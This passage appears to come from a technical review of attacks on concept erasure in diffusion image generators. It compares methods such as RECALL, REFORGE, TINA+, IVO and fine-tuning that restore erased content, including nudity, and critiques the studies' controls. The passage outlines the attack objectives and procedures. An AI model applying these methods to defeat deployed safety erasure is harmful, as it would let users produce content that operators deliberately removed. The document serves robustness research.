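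### How RECALL adjusts the picture

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, leave the prompt alone and optimise the picture. Their attack, RECALL, needs the erased model's weights and one reference picture of the concept, but no unerased model. It searches for a latent $z$ that reduces

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

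Here $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the latent of the reference picture, $c$ is the prompt, and both latents receive the same noise. Both predictions come from the erased model, so when they match, the model processes the attacker's picture as it would the reference.

The reference picture solves this problem with a loss of zero, so the search moves towards a picture of the concept. It starts from a blend of 25 percent reference picture and 75 percent random noise. It then runs through 50 noise levels, and at every fifth one it replaces 5 percent of the latent with the reference latent. If the latent starts with roughly the same proportions as the blend, the reference makes up about 39 percent of it after 20 levels and 55 percent after all 50, not counting anything the optimisation adds.

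RECALL stops as soon as the concept appears, which usually happens early in the search. Its successful attacks took about 65 seconds on average, compared with about 140 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

### RECALL against three robust erasers

Liu and colleagues attacked ten erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler. The table gives success rates in percent, with 50 prompts per object. The two rows marked "unaltered picture" use the reference picture without optimisation. For P4D, the table shows whichever of its two variants did better.

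| Input | Church: AdvUnlearn | Church: RECE | Church: Receler | Parachute: AdvUnlearn | Parachute: RECE | Parachute: Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| P4D | 14 | 28 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 4 | 52 | 10 | 14 | 34 | 30 |
| CCE | 58 | 12 | 26 | 48 | 34 | 38 |
| Unaltered picture, no prompt | 8 | 18 | 16 | 88 | 86 | 88 |
| Unaltered picture and prompt | 4 | 4 | 2 | 52 | 48 | 32 |
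| RECALL | 62 | 46 | 20 | 94 | 88 | 94 |

RECALL restored parachutes far more often than any prompt attack did. Its results for churches were less consistent. It did slightly better than CCE against AdvUnlearn but worse than UnlearnDiffAtk against RECE, and it recovered only 10 of 50 churches from Receler. For nudity, RECALL succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk against all three defenses: 61 percent versus 8 percent against AdvUnlearn, 60 versus 41 against RECE, and 79 versus 56 against Receler.

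The Van Gogh results are weak evidence about image inputs because both attacks succeeded often against all three, RECALL at least 92 percent of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk at least 84 percent. These rates are high partly because Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever Van Gogh appeared among the style classifier's top ten predictions. Even the plain prompts succeeded 74 percent of the time against RECE. When Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with UnlearnDiffAtk, they reported a 2 percent success rate.

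RECALL also works on slightly newer generators, at least against an ordinary eraser. After UCE erased churches from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, RECALL restored them 92 and 94 percent of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues did not test any robust eraser on those versions.

### REFORGE needs only the upload button

A hosted service does not give users its weights, so RECALL can't run directly on one. *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for that situation. The attack turns a reference picture into a crude painting with a few flat colours, which keeps the layout but loses the detail. It then uses the autoencoder of a public Stable Diffusion model to adjust the painting so that its latent is closer to the reference's. Attention maps from the public model concentrate the changes in regions linked to the prompt.

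The attacker submits the adjusted picture with the unchanged prompt and may generate up to ten images. Preparing a picture takes about 35 seconds. The optimisation doesn't use the erased model, so a given prompt and reference produce the same adjusted picture for every eraser.

These tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and included only one of the three robust erasers, AdvUnlearn. The table gives success rates in percent, with REFORGE's results against ESD for comparison. MMA is another attack that alters only the prompt.

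| Eraser and input | Nudity | Parachute | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, prompt only | 4.66 | 4.44 | 14.58 |
| AdvUnlearn, Ring-A-Bell | 2.33 | 2.22 | 10.41 |
| AdvUnlearn, MMA | 1.33 | 6.66 | 12.50 |
| AdvUnlearn, REFORGE | 62.66 | 57.77 | 20.83 |
| ESD, REFORGE | 65.33 | 93.33 | 64.58 |

For nudity, AdvUnlearn had almost no advantage over ESD once the attacker could add a picture. It did better on parachutes, but REFORGE still succeeded more than half the time. The gain for Van Gogh was only three prompts out of 48. REFORGE restored style least, possibly because style depends on fine detail, which the crude painting removes.

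MACE, an ordinary eraser that edits the denoiser with small add-on modules, resisted REFORGE best. The attack restored parachutes 11 percent of the time and produced nudity 15 percent of the time, less often than plain prompts did (24 percent). But in tests by Liu and colleagues, RECALL, a white-box attack, restored parachutes against MACE every time.

### How much of the concept comes from the picture

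Many of the parachutes generated under the RECALL attack could have come from the reference picture itself rather than from the attack's changes to it. When Liu and colleagues supplied the unaltered picture without a prompt, models erased with the three robust methods produced a parachute 86 to 88 percent of the time, not much less often than under RECALL.

The paper does not report how the unerased model responds to this picture, but ConceptPrune gives a rough idea because it barely erased parachutes. ConceptPrune is an ordinary eraser that removes selected neurons, and its model still drew a parachute for 88 percent of plain prompts. Given only the picture, it drew one 84 percent of the time. The robust erasers therefore seem to offer no protection against parachutes when the picture is given without text.

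Adding a prompt that named the parachute restored some protection for three methods. The share of attempts that produced a parachute fell from 88 to 52 percent for AdvUnlearn, from 86 to 48 for RECE and from 88 to 32 for Receler, while ConceptPrune's rose to 98. Weng and colleagues also found that a prompt restored some protection when they gave Receler inverted latents. These drops fit the critics' claim that the text triggers the protection. But ESD's rate rose from 20 percent with the picture alone to 94 percent with the prompt, which is hard to explain.

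Churches give a better test of RECALL because the unaltered reference picture, used with the prompt, brought them back only 2 to 4 percent of the time from the three robust erasers. RECALL succeeded 62 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn and 46 percent against RECE. Closeness to the reference can't explain these higher rates, because the unaltered picture already meets RECALL's objective perfectly. The optimisation may have found something that picture lacked, or the noise in the starting blend may have helped.

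RECALL also had more chances to succeed than the unaltered picture. It checks for the concept throughout its optimisation and stops at the first success, while the unaltered picture appears to have had one attempt per prompt. Liu and colleagues did not give the same noisy blend an equal number of attempts without optimisation, a test that would show how much the optimisation contributes.

Their other experiments answer part of this question. When they made the optimisation steps very small, RECALL succeeded less often, so the search seems to contribute. When they replaced the reference with an unrelated picture, such as a bird, the success rate fell to nearly that of the prompt alone, so extra chances can't account for most of the effect. But these experiments used ESD and UCE, and the one with unrelated pictures covered only nudity.

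The results with unrelated pictures also confirm that the reference has to contain the concept. Increasing the reference's share of the starting picture made RECALL more successful, up to about 30 percent. This could mean that the reference supplies the concept, or that it guides the search towards something still in the model.

The prompt also affects whether the attack succeeds. With the same reference picture, RECALL's success rate for nudity against AdvUnlearn ranged from 32 percent on a set of harmless-looking prompts to 83 percent on prompts already optimised to evade filters. If the model were only reproducing the reference picture, the choice of prompts should matter much less.

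Liu and colleagues argue that RECALL recovers the original range of the concept instead of transforming the reference picture. Its outputs varied more than those made from the reference alone. They also matched their prompts well, with an average CLIP score of 30.28, compared with 28.00 for UnlearnDiffAtk and about 31.8 for the original model. Three other reference pictures worked about as well on models from which ESD and UCE had erased the concept of churches.

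This is decent evidence against wholesale copying. But the diversity scores measure how much the outputs differ from one another, and the CLIP scores measure how well each output matches its prompt. Neither measures how closely the church in an output resembles the church in the reference. A model that placed the same church in 50 different scenes could do well on both. Comparing the two churches directly would be more useful, ideally alongside the similarity between churches that the original model draws without a reference.

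REFORGE has a larger gap in its controls, because Zou and colleagues did not report results for the unoptimised painting or the unaltered reference picture. The unaltered picture might have done just as well in some cases. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an unaltered picture plus a prompt restored parachutes 52 percent of the time after erasure with AdvUnlearn, compared with 58 percent for REFORGE. After erasure with MACE, it restored them 72 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for REFORGE. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and reference pictures. Zou and colleagues did find that the choice of loss affected REFORGE's success, which suggests that optimising the painting helps.

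Neither study ran its attack on a model that had never learned the concept. Pham and colleagues ran this test for inversion, using a generator trained without one digit, and the same approach would work here. A generator trained without parachutes might still be able to clean up a blurred picture of one, because it has learned to draw sky, cloth and rope. If RECALL succeeded on such a generator, its success against an erased model would not be evidence that the concept survived erasure. The critics would have a much stronger case if it failed.

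For AdvUnlearn, the answer hardly depends on RECALL. AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoiser, and CCE recovered churches 58 percent of the time without giving the model a picture during generation. RECE and Receler change the denoiser, so the missing control matters more for them. RECALL's most interesting result here is on RECE's churches, where it did far better than the unaltered picture. On Receler, RECALL's 20 percent is only two prompts above the 16 percent from the picture alone, so it is almost no evidence that Receler retained churches.

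A company that runs an image service has less reason to care about this distinction. If users can upload one picture of a parachute and get many new pictures of parachutes, the erasure has failed, wherever the parachutes came from. For such a company, REFORGE's results against AdvUnlearn are already bad enough to count as a failure.

### Erasers that train on pictures as well as text

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* introduced an early eraser of this type, Co-Erasing, in 2025. It represents the concept with both prompts and the unwanted pictures that those prompts produce, then steers the model away from them. According to the paper, text-only erasure is weak because a prompt doesn't convey everything the model has learned about how a concept looks.

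Simple image guidance can also remove too much, as Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, point out. Their eraser, TICoE, trains on 200 pictures of the concept that the original model generates, picking one at random for each update. On the text side, it encodes a bank of related prompts as embeddings $e_i$ and trains on random blends of them:

$$e_c=\sum_i w_i e_i+\text{noise},\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

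Each blend lies between the prompts, so training covers a region of phrasings instead of one name. The average similarity between the blends and the concept's own embedding levelled off once the bank had about 30 prompts. TICoE samples this region at random and has no inner attack to search for the most dangerous point in it.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, that *Beyond Text Prompts* reports for two prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

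| Eraser | Church: UnlearnDiffAtk | Church: P4D | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: P4D | Tench: UnlearnDiffAtk | Tench: P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76 | 88 | 16 | 26 | 64 | 56 |
| Co-Erasing | 12 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| TICoE | 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 8 |

For churches and Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against TICoE about as often as Zhang and colleagues reported for AdvUnlearn, which needed an inner attack to achieve that resistance. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against TICoE 42 percent of the time, but that count includes bare feet and midriffs, so it isn't comparable with AdvUnlearn's 21 percent. TICoE also seems to do less damage to other concepts than Co-Erasing. After erasing guns with the same bank of prompts, TICoE scored 92 percent on a measure of how well the model still drew similar objects, such as cameras and umbrellas, compared with 30 percent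 for Co-Erasing.

However, these tests used only text attacks. Training on pictures made TICoE hard to break with prompts, but nobody has reported whether it also resists an uploaded picture. Its training pictures are clean images from the original model, unlike RECALL's noisy blends and REFORGE's crude paintings.

VisualErase may resist image inputs better, because it trains the denoiser on noisy pictures with an empty prompt, and the robust erasers did worst on parachutes when the picture came without text. But none of the seven attacks in its tests added a picture to a prompt. IRECE, the repair by Weng and colleagues, works on the latent during generation, so it could in principle also act on a concept from an uploaded picture. Weng and colleagues tested it on inverted latents, but not on RECALL or REFORGE.

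## Chosen starting noise: does regenerating an image show that the concept remains?

RECALL and REFORGE give the erased model a picture that is still partly recognisable. Inversion disguises the picture more thoroughly by calculating the starting noise that would make the model draw it, and this noise looks random to the eye. If the erased model then draws a church, this is weaker evidence that the church was still in the model than critics take it to be. The attacker calculated the noise from a picture of a church, so the noise may be little more than that picture in another form.

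### Running the sampler backwards

These tests rely on DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), a sampler that adds no randomness of its own. Let $a_t$ and $s_t$ again be the amounts of picture and noise in the latent $z_t$, with $a_t^2+s_t^2=1$. Each step uses the denoiser's noise prediction to estimate the finished latent $\hat z_0$, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level:

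$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-s_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{a_t},\qquad z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\hat z_0+s_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

Solving for $z_t$ gives the step in the other direction:

$$z_t=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t),\qquad C_1=\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}},\quad C_2=s_t-C_1s_{t-1}$$

An attacker who starts from a finished picture's latent and repeats this step would recover its starting noise. But $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker can't compute it directly. Standard DDIM inversion gives the denoiser $z_{t-1}$ instead. Neighbouring latents are similar, so each step adds only a small error, but the errors build up over 50 steps.

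### Regenerating pictures of an erased concept

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* applied inversion to nine erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn was the only robust one. The researchers used Renoise, which repeats each backward step to refine it, and gave the model each picture's caption as the prompt. They then generated a picture from the recovered noise and compared it with the original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure in decibels. They treated 25 decibels or more as high quality.

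They also scored each recovered latent by its likelihood under the normal distribution that ordinary starting noise comes from. They measured how far the scores for the concept's pictures lay from the scores of real random noise, then divided that distance by the same distance for unrelated COCO photographs. A ratio near 1 means that pictures of the concept need noise no more unusual than other photographs do. A successful eraser should produce a much higher ratio.

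The table compares AdvUnlearn with the unerased model. "Detected" is the percentage of regenerated pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

| Concept | AdvUnlearn: detected | AdvUnlearn: PSNR | AdvUnlearn: ratio | Unerased: detected | Unerased: PSNR | Unerased: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96 | 28.71 | 2.02 | 96 | 28.71 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 96 | 32.47 | 2.15 | 96 | 32.47 | 2.17 |
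| Garbage truck | 82 | 28.97 | 1.98 | 82 | 28.97 | 1.98 |
| Tench | 78 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 78 | 31.41 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 88 | 27.61 | 1.33 | 88 | 27.61 | 1.76 |

AdvUnlearn's scores are expected, since it leaves the denoiser unchanged. But the other erasers scored almost the same, which is odd because most of them do change the denoiser. For the tench, all seven erasers and the unerased model had a PSNR of 31.41. Something these models share must determine the score, most likely the autoencoder, which loses some detail when it compresses an image. Either none of the seven erasers removed anything, or this measure can't detect removal.

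The likelihood ratios were hardly more informative. The highest, for parachutes erased with ESD, was about 2.4, not far above the unerased model's 2.17. The ratio can also hide damage. After EraseDiff (an ordinary eraser) removed nudity, the noise for nude pictures was five times as far from normal noise as on the unerased model. But the noise for unrelated photographs was fourteen times as far away, so the ratio fell to 0.54, which looks like a complete failure to erase.

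The researchers then looked for several starting latents that lead to the same picture. They took at least ten unrelated photographs, adjusted the latent of each until it decoded to the target picture, and inverted the results to get starting latents. These pointed in quite different directions but all produced roughly the same picture, so an eraser can't block a picture by disabling one starting latent. But the figures were again similar for the unerased model, and some of the variety must come from the autoencoder, whose decoder can turn different latents into nearly the same picture.

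### A reversible step needs no knowledge of churches

A simple example shows why good reconstruction proves so little. Replace the denoiser with a formula that contains no information about pictures, $\epsilon(z)=kz$, where $k$ is any fixed number. The backward step then has an exact solution:

$$z_t=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2kz_t\quad\Rightarrow\quad z_t=\frac{C_1}{1-C_2k}\,z_{t-1}$$

This works for every $k$ except $1/C_2$. The forward step multiplies by the inverse of that fraction, so it exactly undoes the backward step. After 50 backward steps, the "starting noise" is the latent of the church multiplied by a single number, and 50 forward steps restore the church. The formula would reconstruct a tench or a page of random dots equally well.

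A real denoiser is far more complicated, so the equation may have several solutions or none, and an attacker can only solve it approximately. But reversibility comes from the structure of the step, so a step can be reversible even if the denoiser has learned nothing about the picture.

The recovered noise can reveal the trick. With $k=0$, the backward steps only shrink the picture, so the recovered latent is far too small to be typical random noise. The likelihood test in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* checks how probable the noise is, which makes it better evidence than the paper's PSNR scores.

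### What the length of the noise can rule out

The likelihood score has a weakness, which is visible in its formula. For a latent $z$ of $D$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood under a standard normal distribution is

$$-\log p(z)=\frac D2\log 2\pi+\frac12\|z\|^2$$

This formula depends on $z$ only through its length $\|z\|$. Stable Diffusion's latents have 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and in random noise the square of each number averages 1. The typical length is $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, and almost every random draw falls within about 2 of that. Shorter latents have a higher likelihood but are not typical of random noise. A latent of all zeros has the highest likelihood, yet it produced a poor picture in the researchers' test, so they compared scores with those of real noise rather than simply looking for high likelihood.

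A latent can have the right length without resembling noise. If all 16,384 numbers are 1, the length is exactly 128 and the score is exactly average. The formula $\epsilon(z)=kz$ can also pass, because for any given church, some value of $k$ stretches its latent to a length of 128. The denoiser would then reconstruct that church perfectly from noise that scores as typical, despite containing no information about churches. So the length test detects a picture that has shrunk, but not one at the right scale. A stricter test would also check whether neighbouring values in the noise are correlated, as they are in a picture.

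Pictures that the model never learned would make a good control, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* includes a similar test. The researchers cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The regenerated picture had a PSNR of 15, compared with about 26 for the intact church. The likelihood scores correspond to noise lengths of about 133 for the shuffled picture and 126 for the intact one, so the shuffled picture's noise was clearly less typical. In a second example, they inverted a picture generated from very improbable noise, and the regenerated picture had a PSNR of just under 20.

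Inversion on a real denoiser therefore depends on the picture, which the simple formula can't explain. But these are only two examples, and both pictures were unlike anything in ordinary photographs. A picture of a church has sky, stone and straight edges, which a model could know from other photographs even if it had never seen a church. The examples suggest that inversion needs some general knowledge of pictures, but they don't show whether it needs knowledge of churches.

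### An untrained network can also redraw a Van Gogh

The conference version of *TINA+*, which called its attack TINA, uses an empty prompt for both inversion and regeneration. This also disables guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, because the two are now the same. Standard inversion did badly with either prompt. With the concept's name as the prompt, the erased model steered away from the concept, and with an empty prompt, the image lost Van Gogh's style because errors accumulated.

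TINA therefore solves the exact backward step numerically. It takes the standard estimate of $z_t$ and improves it with 25 steps of gradient descent on

$$\big\|C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-z_t\big\|^2$$

The target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. TINA restored Van Gogh's style 70 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn, 74 percent against RECE and 44 percent against STEREO. The paper called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists".

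The later journal version, *TINA+*, undermines that claim. The researchers ran the attack on an untrained denoiser with random weights, which can't contain knowledge of any concept. For each concept, the table gives the percentage of 50 target pictures that a classifier still recognised after regeneration.

| Inversion method on the untrained network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
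| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, skipping the earliest steps | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA restored Van Gogh's style more often from an untrained network than from a model erased with STEREO. Its success rate against AdvUnlearn was 70 percent, only ten points higher than on the untrained network.

On the untrained network, the latents became much too short as the inversion went on, as they do in the simple example with $k=0$. TINA+ guards against this. If someone adds ordinary noise to a picture's latent $z_0$, the expected squared length at each noise level is

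$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2=a_t^2\|z_0\|^2+s_t^2D$$

TINA+ penalizes a squared length more than ten standard deviations below this value, which allows lengths down to about 121 at the last step. It also mixes random noise directly into the picture in place of the first tenth of the backward steps, where the calculation is most fragile.

The penalty removed the false successes on the untrained network, but the Van Gogh results for AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO stayed within two points of TINA's. This is fairly good evidence that these denoisers still do something useful with a Van Gogh that an untrained denoiser doesn't.

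### What TINA+ found in each eraser

The table gives success rates in percent for objects, with UnlearnDiffAtk for comparison.

| Eraser and attack | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | 66 | 32 | 58 | 46 |
| ESD, TINA+ | 90 | 74 | 84 | 64 |
| AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| AdvUnlearn, TINA+ | 92 | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
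| STEREO, TINA+ | 78 | 66 | 80 | 66 |

For nudity, TINA+ succeeded 92 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn, 93 percent against RECE and 97 percent against STEREO. TINA's rates were 79 to 81 percent. However, the two attacks appear to have been tested on different numbers of cases (the percentages are consistent with 118 for TINA+ and 142 for TINA), so the higher rates don't show that TINA+ is a stronger attack.

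AdvUnlearn's results were predictable because it leaves the denoiser unedited. RECE edits only the matrices that process text, so its unprompted predictions may not have changed much either. Both results confirm that these erasers block only the text route to the concept, as their designs imply.

STEREO retrains the denoiser, so its results are more informative. Forget-Me-Not (FMN), an ordinary eraser, is a rough stand-in for an unerased model, because UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it at least 98 percent of the time for each of the four objects. TINA+ succeeded against FMN 82 to 94 percent of the time, 14 to 24 points more than against STEREO. STEREO's training evidently affected the unprompted denoiser, but not nearly enough to stop it from regenerating these pictures.

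Neither *TINA+* nor *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* includes a model trained without images of the concept, a control that was also missing for RECALL. TINA+ fails on an untrained network, but that network hasn't learned to generate sky or stone either, so the failure doesn't show that the attack requires a model that has learned about churches.

*TINA+* also recorded the denoiser's internal responses to the noise recovered for four objects. The noise itself did not group by object, but the responses formed four distinct clusters. This result is flawed as direct evidence that the concepts survive, because the noise for each object went through a different model, the one with that object erased. The clusters could therefore reflect differences between the four models.

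TINA+ also worked on PixArt, an image generator with a newer, transformer-based architecture. After the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from it, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ restored them in 42 of 50 cases. ESD does not use adversarial training, so the result does not show whether TINA+ would work against adversarially trained erasers on this architecture.

### Noise optimised for the concept

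Inversion aims to reproduce one particular picture. An attacker can instead adjust the starting noise until the model draws something new that contains the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* does this with an attack called IVO (initial latent variable optimisation). IVO inverts a reference picture on the original model to get a first latent $z_T^{(0)}$, then changes the latent to reduce

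$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,c,t)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T^{(0)},\varnothing,t)\big\|^2$$

The first term has the same form as P4D's loss, except that the noise varies and the prompt $c$ stays fixed. The second term keeps the erased model's prediction close to the original model's prediction from the reference noise alone. IVO needs the weights of both models, so it is more useful as a test than as a practical attack.

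The table shows percentages averaged over six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column is the share of ordinary pictures in which the concept still appeared without an attack.

| Eraser | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0 | 58.1 | 94.2 |
| AEGIS | 25.2 | 72.5 | 97.3 |
| RECE | 8.0 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5 | 25.7 | 57.5 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 24.8 | 59.6 |
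| CeFlune | 3.2 | 26.6 | 43.5 |

AEGIS did worst, but this version already failed on a quarter of ordinary pictures, so it was probably much weaker than the one Li and colleagues tested. CeFlune, the paper's own eraser, has no inner attack. It finds the layers whose activity differs most clearly between the concept's prompt and an empty one, and retrains only those. It resisted IVO best, though erasing parachutes lowered the CLIP score for unrelated captions from 25.75 to 19.58, a sign of serious general damage.

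IVO's rates are hard to compare with the other columns because the attack makes 30 pictures for each prompt and counts a success if the detector finds the concept in any of them. It generates one picture from the latent of each of five reference pictures, and another after each of five updates to that latent. Repeated attempts would raise the score even without the attack. If every attempt succeeded independently at the no-attack rate for its concept, 30 ordinary pictures per prompt would include a success about 70 percent of the time for AdvUnlearn and 45 percent for STEREO. These estimates are too high because failures tend to cluster on certain prompts, but they show how much the number of attempts could matter. The paper doesn't report how often 30 pictures from unoptimised noise would include a success.

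An ablation on ESD comes closest to filling this gap. When IVO started from random noise instead of an inverted reference picture, its success rate fell from 95 to 61 percent. Removing either term of the loss lowered the rate by at most five points. The reference picture therefore contributes much more than either term, and some of the concept may come from the picture, as with RECALL. The outputs resembled their references more than unrelated pictures would, but weren't copies.

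### Trying again with ordinary noise

Users of a hosted service normally can't submit a latent, but anyone can regenerate an image from new random noise. This is a much weaker attack than inversion, though its successes are stronger evidence that the concept remains, because random noise contains no picture of a church and any church in the output came from the model.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested erased models this way and found nearly 1,000 failures among 4,000 pictures. They then changed only the noise for prompts that had seemed safe with the benchmark's fixed noise, and the erased content came back in up to 55 percent of pictures, depending on the eraser. They call this "probabilistic forgetting".

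Their explanation is that ordinary erasers waste most of their training. An eraser samples starting noise at random, and much of that noise no longer leads to the concept, so the updates teach the model little. Their remedy gives more weight to noise that still causes failures. For each batch of starting latents, a classifier scores how strongly the concept appears in the resulting pictures. The erasing loss for latent $i$ then gets the weight

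$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is the classifier's score and $N$ is the size of the batch. A latent that produces no trace of the concept gets a weight near zero. Across four erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the number of failures by 61.4 percent on average.

Komaei Koma and colleagues report that the method also lowered the success rates of black-box and white-box attacks. If so, some of the protection against random noise carried over to deliberate attacks, which the training didn't simulate. The reweighting changes how the denoiser responds to the concept over a wider range of latents, so there would be fewer weak spots for an adversarial prompt to exploit.

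### Searching for bad noise during training

Reweighting still depends on random sampling to find the bad noise. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) searches for it directly, adding an attack on the starting noise to the eraser's training. The prompt names the concept and stays fixed while gradient steps change the noise. These steps raise the picture's scores from models that rate how well it matches the prompt and predict how much people would like it. Another term keeps the noise close to normal. The eraser then trains on the best noise found, using its usual loss, and the search starts again on the updated model.

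The test used SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can generate an image in one step. The search therefore takes much less computation, since each attempt needs only one pass through the denoiser. The table gives the percentage of images with explicit content after erasure, for 200 prompts. ACE, EAP and AGE are three other erasers. The "shorter training" column shows the usual method with its training cut to the amount that the version with optimised noise received.

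| Eraser | Usual method, one fixed noise | Usual method, 20 random noises | Shorter training, 20 random noises | Optimised noise, 20 random noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 8.6 |
| Receler | 22.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| ACE | 13.5 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| EAP | 6.0 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| AGE | 6.5 | 9.4 | 34.7 | 7.7 |

The fixed noise and the 20 random ones gave fairly similar failure rates per picture, so a test with one noise per prompt can estimate how often a single picture fails. It does not measure the risk from repeated attempts. If a prompt fails 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who generates 20 pictures has an 88 percent chance of at least one failure. A small fixed-noise test can also rank erasers wrongly. For EAP and AGE, it showed two more failures after training on optimised noise, while the larger test showed clear improvements.

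Receler improved most, from 16.9 to 1.6 percent. Applying the earlier reweighting method to Receler on this generator gave 12.9 percent, so searching for bad noise worked far better than relying on it to occur by chance. Reweighting made ACE slightly worse, at 15.7 percent.

The benefits were less consistent for art styles. Averaged over ten styles, a classifier recognised the erased style in 6.4 percent of pictures from Receler with optimised noise, down from 19.2 percent, but it also recognised the other nine styles slightly less often. For EAP, the rate barely changed, from 31.8 to 31.4 percent. For objects, the erased object already appeared in less than half a percent of pictures with the usual methods, so there was almost no room for improvement.

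These comparisons use ordinary prompts and random noise, which are an easier test than the inner attack, so some improvement was to be expected. They don't show that training on optimised noise protects against adversarial prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues themselves say that this training doesn't guarantee removal under every possible noise or against adaptive attacks.

Both training methods search for adversarial starting noise using a prompt that names the concept, whereas TINA+ inverts an image without a prompt. A model could therefore learn to avoid generating a church when prompted for one, whatever the starting noise, but still regenerate a church without a prompt. Similarly, in the VisualErase ablation, training stopped TINA+ only if it included an empty prompt.

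## Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights

All the attacks so far leave the erased model's weights unchanged and search for an input that makes it generate the erased concept. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also change them, and adversarial training on inputs gives no direct protection against that. The inner attack holds the weights $\theta$ fixed while it varies the input, so training lowers the erasing loss for many inputs at one setting of the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights to $\theta+\Delta$. The loss might rise slowly or steeply as they change, and nothing in the objectives of AdvUnlearn or STEREO favours a slow rise.

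The obvious attack is to fine-tune the model on pictures of the concept, and Pham and colleagues set it aside as trivial. Erased concepts can also return when nobody is trying to recover them.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on other concepts of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of different celebrities. They chose the new concepts at random, to imitate a developer who wants to improve a model and has no interest in the erased content.

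They tested seven erasers, none of which was robust. The table gives the percentage of pictures from version 1.4 in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning. The objects are cars, ships and birds.

| Eraser | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after | Iron Man: before | Iron Man: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
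| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For several erasers, fine-tuning almost completely undid the erasure of celebrities and objects. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back.

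This is better evidence that a concept survived erasure than most attacks with pictures or chosen noise provide. The fine-tuning pictures didn't show the erased celebrities, so the model must have got their faces from its own weights. But "unrelated" overstates how different the training data is from the erased concepts. Another celebrity's portrait is about as close to the erased concept as a picture can be without showing it, and a random photograph of some other object might have a car in the background.

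Fine-tuning barely changed UCE, although learned embeddings and inverted latents easily recover concepts from it. A method can evidently resist fine-tuning without resisting unusual inputs. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because its formula maps the concept's name directly to something more general, such as "a person". RECE makes the same kind of edit, so it may share this stability, but they didn't test it. On at least one task, though, even the fine-tuned UCE model sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one.

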